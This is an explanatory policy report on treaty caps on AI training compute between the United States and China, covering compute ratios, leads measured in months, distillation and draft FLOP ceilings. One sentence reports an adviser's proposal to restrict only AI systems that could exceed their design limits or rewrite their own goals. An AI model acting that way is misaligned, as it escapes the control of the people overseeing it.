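# Proportional and absolute caps on AI compute and capability in international agreements

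## What a cap on AI would limit, and the forms it can take

An international cap on AI is a numerical limit that states agree to place on the computation that goes into AI systems, on what those systems can do, or on how fast either may grow. No such agreement exists. Most proposals concern the United States and China, and these all have to account for the United States having roughly nine times as much AI computing power as China. A treaty could give both countries the same limit, but the United States would then have to give up most of its lead or let China catch up. It could keep the nine-to-one ratio, which would formalize China's inferior position. Or it could set a ratio in between, such as the five to three agreed for American and Japanese battleship tonnage in 1922.

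The choice between a proportional and an absolute cap affects how far apart the parties end up in AI compute or capability, whether inspectors can check the limit, and whether either government would sign and then comply. Since no state has yet been subject to a cap on AI, the evidence comes from older arms treaties, experiments on fairness and bargaining, and theory.

### Compute, chips and training runs

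"Compute" can mean either the computing work that trains or runs an AI system or the stock of chips able to do that work. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication, and they rate chips in FLOP per second. The two units are related as distance is to speed, and a treaty that confused them would be unenforceable.

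A training run is the stretch of computation in which a developer adjusts the internal numbers of a model until it performs well. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached. The compute of a run follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second of each chip × seconds of running time × share of the rated speed that the chips achieve in practice

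A developer with 100,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieving 40 per cent of that, finishes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. A developer with 20,000 of these chips needs about 145 days. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on any single run would apply equally to both, although the first could complete twelve such runs in a year and the second only two. A limit on the number of chips would slow everything a developer does with them but rule out no particular run, because a developer with a modest stock could still reach 10²⁶ FLOP given enough time.

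The chips that train models also run finished models for users (deployment) and carry out the many small experiments that make up research. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) considers a cap on companies' research and development compute that leaves deployment free. The United States now has nine units of compute to China's one. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for deployment against China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. A cap on research compute alone could thus produce parity in research while giving the United States a larger lead in deployment than it now has in total compute.

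### How far apart the two countries are

Parrack, published on 29 October 2026, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. Of the current estimates, this is the closest to what a limit on national totals would cover. The gap between individual companies is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, because research speed increases less than proportionally with compute.

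The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, arrives at a much larger number, 16 to 1. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, this compares the AI compute available to the top American labs with what is available to the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. The ratio measures access to chips and doesn't show how much of that access either side uses for training.

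The rented part makes the 16 to 1 ratio rather unstable. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. If the rule works, the ratio will widen even though no chips change hands. A treaty would need to specify whether a chip in a third country, rented by a Chinese company, counts towards China's total, the host country's, or no country's.

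The two countries are much closer in the quality of their models. ChinaTalk puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones in late 2026. It starts from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the lag averages about seven months. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so the ChinaTalk article suggests that the true lead is about two months longer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, puts the lead at six to twelve months, according to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador* (2026).

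A sixteenfold advantage in compute can yield a lead of only half a year, partly because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the step before. IFP estimates that a 16 to 1 advantage should by itself be worth about 13 months. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the lead, the four doublings in 16 to 1 are worth a little over three months each, and cutting the American advantage to 8 to 1 would shorten the US lead by about three months.

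Chinese developers also catch up by training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. IFP estimates that this recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. ChinaTalk suspects the true figure is somewhat higher, because followers also pick up published techniques and buy training data more cheaply a few months late. It estimates that without any of this, China would be 13 to 14 months behind. Evidence on distillation is scarce, and these numbers could easily be off by some months. They still matter for the design of a cap, because a limit on compute affects only one of the factors that determine the gap between the two countries' models.

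### The forms of a cap

A per-run ceiling limits the compute used in any single training run. It is the same for developers in every country, so the parties have no allowance to divide between them. A national total limits all the AI compute a state may hold or use, and negotiators must decide how large each party's total should be relative to the other's.

An equal ceiling sets the same number for each party. A ratio cap sets one party's total as a fixed share of another's. A percentage cut reduces each party's starting level by the same percentage, which keeps the existing ratio. Negotiators can also set a different fixed number for each side. The table applies these rules to a case where the United States starts with 90 units of compute and China with 10. The last column gives China's limit if the United States later chooses to go down to 40 units, which is below its own limit.

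| Rule | US limit | China's limit | China's limit if the US holds only 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fixed numbers, 50 and 30 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Ratio cap of 5:3, with a separate US ceiling of 50 | 50 | 30, if the US holds 50 | 24 |
| Percentage cut of 50% | 45 | 5 | 5 |

The terms "proportional" and "absolute" are both ambiguous. A "proportional" cap may be a fixed ratio between the parties or the same percentage cut for each, and China's limit could be 30 units or 5 depending on which is meant. An "absolute" cap may be one number for all parties or a different fixed number for each, and those numbers can be set in a ratio. The naval treaty of 1922 allowed the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and Japan 315,000. People remember the treaty for this 5:3 ratio, but the limits were fixed. If the United States had stopped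 at 400,000 tons, Japan's limit would still have been 315,000.

Under a true ratio cap, one party's limit changes with the other's total, so Japan's would have dropped to 240,000. A ratio alone does not limit total compute. At 5:3, both countries could multiply their compute by ten and still comply, which is why the table adds a separate ceiling for the United States. A treaty meant to limit the dangers of AI, as well as the rivalry over it, would need such a ceiling. The weaker party also needs a count of the stronger party's chips to calculate its own limit, and if that count is 20 per cent too low, its allowance will be 20 per cent too low as well.

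A percentage cut has a different weakness, which is that it depends on a baseline. The parties must agree on how much compute each held on some date, and a state that anticipates the date has a reason to buy chips before then.

All these rules limit compute, while most of the worry is about what models can do. Compute becomes a less reliable guide to capability as better methods let developers reach the same capability with less of it, which is known as algorithmic progress. Some proposals therefore use other kinds of limits. A capability cap limits what a model may be able to do, as measured by tests. According to Xataka, OpenAI has proposed a cap of this type, which would limit the intelligence of AI systems and make further advances conditional on proof of safeguards. A speed limit restricts how fast capability or compute may grow, or requires a wait between one generation of models and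 the next. Amodei wants a speed limit for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help.

"Pacing", the word that dominated the debate in the second half of 2026, is broader than any of these caps. It means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than would be possible, and it does not require an internationally agreed number. In a report on automating AI research, IFP calls the term vague and proposes a conditional version. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a developer crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to shift chips and staff to deployment or safety work. Development on these terms might still be much faster than today's, and a government could accept them while rejecting every cap in the table.

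### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The pressure for a slowdown has come largely from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, which IFP discusses at length, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Amodei called for pacing in an essay in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed him. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported slowing some of their work, though these company decisions do not bind any state. According to Xataka, OpenAI temporarily suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model until January at the earliest.

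President Trump has rejected a slowdown repeatedly. He has called safety concerns a "hoax", as TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) notes. On 24 September, as Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington, he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position; the remark appears in The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). In November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). ("SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's preferred name for AI.)

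Trump may well be right about China's position. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (2026). Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which is closer to a capability cap than to any limit on chips. China's position also reflects suspicion of American motives. Amodei's September essay paired pacing with measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see the whole American debate as an argument about how to contain China.

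China and the United States have agreed to talk about AI. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's list of results from the September visit, includes a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents. The item on AI sets no limits. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), an article on the technology site ChinaTechNews, notes that the arrangement includes no commitment to slow development.

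Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. At a press conference, Trump spoke of creating "certain joint safety mechanisms" with Xi, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* (2026).

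Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the first round of the AI dialogue in September. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the next round would take place on 27 November, but in early December The Free Press Journal, drawing on the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Trump expects Xi at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

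## How each rule changes the gap between a stronger and a weaker party

If the United States and China negotiate a cap, both will want to know how it would change the gap between them, which depends on how they measure the gap. A rule can keep the ratio between two states the same while halving the absolute difference, or while tripling the time the weaker state needs to catch up.

Suppose state A has a stock of chips worth 900 units of compute and state B has one worth 100, which is roughly the ratio between the United States and China. The table shows how several rules would affect their holdings.

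| Rule | A | B | Ratio | Difference | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement yet | 900 | 100 | 9:1 | 800 | – | – |
| Equal ceiling of 100 | 100 | 100 | 1:1 | 0 | −89% | none |
| Both halve their stock | 450 | 50 | 9:1 | 400 | −50% | −50% |
| Both give up 50 units | 850 | 50 | 17:1 | 800 | −6% | −50% |
| Ratio cap of 5:3, A stays at 900 | 900 | up to 540 | 1.7:1 | 360 | none | up to +440% |
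| Both grow by 20% | 1,080 | 120 | 9:1 | 960 | +20% | +20% |
| Convergence over ten years, A stays at 900 | 900 | 900 in year ten | 1:1 | 0 | none | about +25% a year |

If party A has 900 units of compute and party B has 100, halving both stocks removes 450 units from A and 50 from B but still leaves A with nine times as much as B. A can point to the units it scrapped and call this a large concession, while B can point to the unchanged ratio and call it no concession at all. If each side instead gives up 50 units, A loses less than 6 percent of its stock and B loses half.

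Growth at equal rates keeps the ratio between A and B constant but adds 160 units to the difference in the first year. After five years A would have about 2,240 units and B about 250, a difference of almost 2,000. How much this should worry B depends on what the compute is for. Each doubling of training compute tends to add a similar step in capability, so the ratio better indicates the gap between the two states' models. The difference matters more for running finished models, because the 900th unit does about as much work as the first.

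Convergence can follow more than one path. If B grows by a constant rate of about 25 per cent a year, it has only 300 units after five years and adds 178 in the tenth year alone. If B adds 80 units every year, the ratio falls from 9:1 to 5:1 in the first year and to 1.8:1 by the fifth. A would presumably prefer the first schedule, because it delays most of A's relative loss and gives A time to see whether B is complying.

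The last two columns compare each limit with what the states hold now, which can mislead when both are growing. Suppose both would have doubled their compute next year without an agreement. A limit of 900 would then leave A with half the compute it would otherwise have had, even though the table shows no change. An equal ceiling of 100 would also leave B with half. The limits also don't supply any chips. A 5:3 cap allows B to hold 540 units, but if B can't make or buy that many, the real ratio will stay closer to 9:1 than to 5:3.

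### Equal models and unequal deployment

The table omits a per-run ceiling because it doesn't change either state's stock. Neither state may exceed the ceiling in any training run, so if their methods are equally good, their best models should be about equally capable. A can still do nine times as many runs, which lets it try more variations and keep the best, or train separate models for separate tasks.

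Most of each state's compute would go to work far below the per-run ceiling. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that even American companies have spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. According to IFP, the leading companies now use more compute to develop their next models than to serve customers with current ones. Both can be true because much of development consists of experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend far more compute on experiments than on final training runs. The ceiling would allow all of these experiments as long as each stayed below it.

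The gap is easier to see once the models are deployed. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares AI systems to "virtual employees", whose number depends directly on a country's compute. If one unit of compute can run 1,000 of them, A can run 900,000 and B 100,000, all equally able. Parrack applies the same arithmetic to security, arguing that with nine times the compute, the United States could field several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else. Parrack treats nine to one as roughly a minimum, because the US advantage in deployment rises to 17 to 1 if the United States uses only as much compute for research as China does.

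Having nine times as many AI workers need not bring nine times the benefit. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* expects China to be strongest in applications, since it already outdoes the United States in most advanced manufacturing and in building infrastructure such as high-speed rail. Some of A's AI workers would also serve customers abroad. RAND counts such exports as a source of influence, but they add less to A's own economy or defence than the nine-to-one ratio suggests.

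A per-run ceiling therefore leaves A with nearly all of its material advantage and lets B match A only in the size of its largest model. An equal ceiling on national totals would equalise models, research and deployment, so A would have to give up much more.

### Turning a ratio into a lead in time

Governments usually describe leads in the AI race in months, so the following calculation converts a ratio of compute into a lead in time. Only its starting figure comes from IFP; the rest is original to this report.

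Suppose that the compute of both states grows by the same factor, g, each year. B will reach A's present level after T years, when

100 × gᵀ = 900

Dividing by 100 gives gᵀ = 9, and taking logarithms gives T = ln 9 / ln g. For any ratio R between the stronger and the weaker state,

lead in years = ln R / ln g

The stronger party's lead in time depends on the ratio between the two parties' stocks and on how fast they grow, not on their absolute size. Halving both stocks therefore leaves the lead unchanged unless growth also changes.

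To find a realistic g, one can start from IFP's estimate that a 16:1 advantage is worth about 13 months when the weaker side doesn't copy. According to ChinaTalk, IFP based this on how capability has risen with compute in the past. Solving for g gives about 13, which means each side's compute would grow thirteenfold a year. Stocks of chips grow far more slowly than that, so the figure makes sense only as growth in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were additional chips. If chips double in a year and better methods make each chip three times as useful, effective compute grows sixfold.

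At g = 13, a 9:1 ratio is a lead of about 10 months. If an agreement slowed g to 2, the same ratio would be a lead of about 3.2 years. The middle column of the next table shows what happens if an agreement stops all growth in chips but better methods keep tripling effective compute every year, an illustrative rate.

| Ratio | g = 13 | g = 3 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:1 | 13 months | 2.5 years | 4 years |
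| 9:1 | 10 months | 2 years | 3.2 years |
| 3:1 | 5 months | 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 5:3 | 2 months | 6 months | 9 months |

A ratio cap combined with a slowdown thus lengthens the leader's lead in time. B would keep the same share of A's compute but would need more than three years to reach A's present level, instead of the ten months it needs now. On these assumptions, a slowdown that China might accept as even-handed because it preserves the ratio would strongly favour the United States.

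It also gives the negotiators something to trade. At g = 2, a ratio of only 1.8:1 would preserve A's ten-month lead. A could go from 9:1 to the old naval ratio of 5:3 and lose less than two months of its lead. Its deployment advantage would shrink much more, from nine times to 1.7 times, so whether this is a good bargain for A depends on which advantage it values more.

The size of the effect depends on the current value of g, and published estimates disagree. In its August 2026 report on automating AI research, IFP associated a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of about eight months, and cited an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven more. A lead of 15 months at 10:1 implies that g is about 6. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, which puts g between about 3 and 10. Across this range, a 9:1 ratio now gives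 a lead of between ten months and almost two years. A slowdown to g = 2 would bring that lead to 3.2 years in every case, which is less than double the current lead if g is now about 3.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing growth in chips with growth in effective compute. Parrack describes the American lead in compute as "multiyear" but puts the lead in research and development at a few months. Both can be true. If stocks of chips double or triple each year, China needs two to three years to accumulate as many as the United States has today, but better methods let it match today's American models much sooner.

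### Whose compute counts

The formula needs the compute ratio between projects that train models, which may be very different from the ratio between national totals. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, once assumed that the United States had five times China's compute and still expected a lead of only three to six months. The group's *Why America Wins* attributes this to how each country divides its chips. Google held about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent, and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. The lead depends on the amount in a single project, so China could catch up or even lead by concentrating its chips better.

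Suppose A's 900 units are split equally among five companies, with 180 each, while B's government pools all 100 of its own. A's largest project then has 1.8 times the compute of B's, a lead of under three months at g = 13. Under a 5:3 ratio cap, B could pool 540 units, three times as many as any company in A. B would then have the most compute in a single project, which is what matters for training, and the slowdown would lengthen B's lead rather than A's. At g = 2, a 3:1 advantage is worth 1.6 years. Before agreeing to 5:3 on national totals, a government would be wise to check whether it could pool its own compute if it had to.

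### When a slowdown begins

A lead in months can also be measured backward or forward in time. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap, how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, from a forward-looking gap, how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Most published figures are backward-looking. For example, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier.

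The two gaps are equal while growth is steady, but they diverge on the day an agreement takes effect. If g drops from 13 to 2, the forward-looking gap at 9:1 jumps from 10 months to 3.2 years, because B must now cover the same distance at the slower pace. The backward-looking gap is still 10 months, since A's past hasn't changed. It rises to about 19 months after a year and reaches 3.2 years only when B arrives at the level A had on the first day. During the first year, the usual statistics would greatly understate how much the agreement had favoured A.

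### How copying changes the result

The formula wrongly assumes that the two sides develop separately. The Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* likens Chinese labs to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The skier also slows down when the boat does. According to the article, American companies now devote more than half of their compute to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its successful attempts at problems. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, gives Chinese companies much of the benefit without the expense. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

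In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that analysts should estimate the gap that would exist if the United States slowed down. They separate what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training material and espionage. Today's gap reflects both, and a slowdown would affect them differently.

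IFP's estimate that distillation recovers half of a 13-month lead fits two different accounts of how copying works. One is that copying acts as extra compute. Halving the lead is equivalent to cutting the compute ratio from 16:1 to 4:1, so distillation would make each Chinese chip about four times as useful. If the same factor applied to B, its effective disadvantage would fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, and A's lead would be about four months at g = 13 and 14 months at g = 2. Copying would make the lead much shorter, but a slowdown would still lengthen it by the same proportion as it would without copying.

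Copying may instead take a fixed amount of time. If B needs seven months to collect a new model's outputs, train on them and release the result, it stays seven months behind whether A advances quickly or slowly. A slowdown would then leave A's lead at seven months but shrink its advantage in effective compute, from 4.5-fold at g = 13 to 1.5-fold at g = 2. If A stopped altogether, B would catch up within seven months.

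The evidence partly supports both accounts. Epoch AI observes that even a company that instantly understood a rival's innovations would need a new training run of perhaps three months, plus time to work out which ideas are good. That delay doesn't depend on how fast the leader is moving. But Epoch AI also doubts that such spillovers can make up for a tenfold difference in compute, given how much companies still have to spend on their own experiments. IFP notes that a small model gains less from a large teacher, so a developer short of chips is also worse at copying. Epoch AI finds that the Chinese lag has varied between four and 14 months since 2023, a range wide enough to fit either account.

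Defences against copying would bring the result closer to the simple formula. Anthropic says that its recent measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it doubts that they will work permanently. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to the Hindustan Times. If an agreement slowed both sides while American companies protected their models from copying, both changes would lengthen the American lead, and China would have good reason to ask for access to models or methods in return.

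### Compute and the speed of research

The formula also assumes that methods improve equally fast on both sides. A side with more compute can run more experiments and, increasingly, more AI systems that do research, so it should find improvements sooner. Parrack estimates that a lab with a 3.5-fold compute advantage gains only about 1.9-fold, because only some research can be done in parallel. A lab with more chips can test many ideas at once, but it still has to wait for one experiment's result before designing another that depends on it.

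The figure fits a rule in which research speed rises with the square root of compute, since √3.5 is about 1.87. Halving a lab's research compute would then slow its research by about 29 per cent. If state A cut its compute from 900 units to 100 and every activity shrank in proportion, it would lose 89 per cent of its chips but only two-thirds of its research speed. A's research would be about 1.3 times as fast as B's at a 5:3 compute ratio, compared with three times as fast at 9:1. These national figures assume that each state pools its research, and A's would be lower if its companies duplicated one another's work.

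A difference in research speed accumulates if the results stay secret. Suppose two labs have compute in the ratio 3.5:1 and an agreement prevents either from adding chips. The larger lab triples its effective compute each year through better methods, while the smaller one, working at 1/1.9 of the speed, increases its own by a factor of about 1.8. After one year, the ratio of their effective compute has widened from 3.5:1 to about 5.9:1. In practice, though, according to Astral Codex Ten, most advances in one country soon spread to the other or are stolen, which would explain why better-equipped American labs haven't pulled steadily away.

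The square-root rule is rough and could be wrong in either direction. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in mental labour. The interviews pointed to compute for experiments as a likely bottleneck even then. A 3.5-fold compute advantage could be worth more than the rule's 1.9 if compute is the main constraint on research, or less if the need to run experiments in sequence is the tighter constraint. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the ability to divide research into parallel tasks may matter much more once automation makes research inputs grow very fast. Parrack expects a compute advantage to translate increasingly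 into research speed as AI improves. If so, a ratio cap signed today would favour the stronger party more with each new generation of models.

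## Ceilings on training compute: the numbers proposed and how they age

The treaty drafts that name a number mostly cap the compute used in a single training run, so the United States and China don't have to argue over ratios. These ceilings weaken over time because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations. A ceiling that rules out a dangerous model this year may allow it two or three years later.

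*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four name thresholds, and the other four focus on verification and leave the number open. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher's group, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a halt the only acceptable answer to the risk that superintelligent AI causes human extinction. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the limit ten times higher. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre) would allow training runs a thousand times larger than Scher's limit.

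| Draft | Ban on runs above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100 chips, about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, licence above 10¹⁷ |
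| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, licence above 10¹⁸ |

Nvidia's H100 AI chip is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so Miotti's speed limit of 10¹⁹ corresponds to about 10,000 of them. If that limit applies to the training cluster, it would constrain developers long before the ceiling on runs does, because a cluster of that size would need more than three years at full rated speed to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

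How much a ceiling restrains each side depends on how high it is. A developer with 100,000 such chips, achieving 40 per cent of their rated speed, would need about 290 days for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer with 20,000 would need four years, so in practice a 10²⁷ ceiling restrains only the party with the most chips, and only slightly. At 10²⁴, a run would take the first developer seven hours and the second a day and a half, so the ceiling restrains both from training larger models that they could easily train.

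### The Scher draft, step by step

Under the Scher draft, each member state promises not to train AI systems above the thresholds and to prevent every company, laboratory or individual in its jurisdiction from doing so. The United States and China would lead the coalition and try to bring in as many other countries as possible. States that stay out would have great difficulty buying AI chips, because the draft has a presumption against selling to them.

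In Scher and colleagues' proposal, a developer's duties depend on the size of the training run, and runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. They chose this threshold partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, since sixteen H100s would take about a week to do that much computation.

A developer's government must report any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance to a Coalition Technical Body, along with all the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors from the United States and China must both be physically present and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. The body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

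The proposed agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, although its governing body could make exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant or teaches it to solve problems. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. The largest group that could stay undeclared, 16 H100s, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

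The draft does not cap a country's total compute. A party can keep any number of chips in declared facilities and do any number of permitted runs, unless the two leading governments agree to limit yearly chip production. The draft therefore does not threaten the American advantage in running finished models.

Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses and expect them to change. The technical body proposes changes, and an Executive Council must approve them. The council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's director-general can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A lasting reduction therefore needs the consent of both governments, and a government whose companies were about to profit from a better method could restore the old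 number by withholding its vote.

The group would rather limit what models can do, but it chose to limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing afterwards comes too late if the model is already dangerous. A developer can calculate the compute of a run in advance, and inspectors can check the calculation. The draft cites as a precedent the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons each. That treaty also set an equal ceiling on single events, but it limited the size of the explosion itself, whereas a cap on FLOP limits only one ingredient of a model, so a developer can still find ways to get a more capable model from the same amount of compute.

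### How a fixed ceiling weakens

Suppose better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *a* each year. A ceiling of C FLOP will then admit, after t years, models that would have needed C × aᵗ FLOP on the day of signing. The time until the ceiling admits k times as much effective compute is

t = ln k / ln a

Scher and colleagues use a = 3, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues later estimated about 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). The last column of the table uses a still faster rate for illustration.

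| Effective compute the ceiling admits | a = 3 | a = 6 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the original | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3 years |

If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, less than four years of progress separate the strictest of the four bans from the loosest. At that rate, the Scher ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP already restricts capability less than it did in 2025. It was then just below the training compute of three openly available models that the paper mentions: DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP), DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10²⁴). A year of sixfold progress would let a developer match all three without exceeding the ceiling. Scher and colleagues kept the same thresholds in the 2026 conference version of their paper.

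The lower threshold ages in the same way. After 2.6 years, a run of 10²² FLOP could produce what took 10²⁴ at the start, so 16 undeclared chips could train the kind of model the treaty was meant to ban within a week. If progress continued long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous, and the authors doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

Averages also conceal sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. At the threefold rate, an innovation of that size could shorten the ceiling's useful life by about two years, perhaps with no warning to the inspectors.

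Nobody outside the leading companies knows the current rate well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first and usually longest stage of training. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. These figures don't give a value for *a*, because bigger runs and better methods both lower the loss. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* also mentions that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits to having used little test data. Better evidence exists but is mostly secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted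 most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, because it might help other developers.

A low ceiling may age more slowly than the table suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP. If that pattern is common, estimates based on the largest models overstate the progress available to a developer limited to less than 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a further advantage of a strict ceiling over a loose one.

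Under the Scher draft, producing text with an existing model doesn't count as training. A developer could therefore use a model from before the treaty to generate training examples for a new, smaller one, and the compute used to train the older model wouldn't count towards the limit. The list of approved methods could close this gap, since it covers ways of generating data, but only if someone thinks to exclude this practice.

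### What the models of 2026 needed

Anthropic recently gave the clearest evidence of how far compute and capability have diverged. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI's publication of its loss figures by releasing the same kind of data for Anthropic. It also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many of them far less, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post points out that the very largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

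A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would have stopped none of the models Kaplan was describing, since their developer could have trained each one with ten times as much compute and still complied. Miotti's and Aguirre's drafts also require a licence from 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have brought some of these models under supervision, but how many is unclear because Kaplan's figure has no lower bound.

In 2025 a ceiling of 10²⁷ looked closer to the frontier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that a run of that size would take at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of that year and would have had to use about half of them for three months. Josh You thought this would be irresponsible because the company needed so many chips for its users and experiments. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than its predecessor.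 Drafts with a 10²⁷ ceiling therefore banned runs that companies already had good commercial reasons to avoid.

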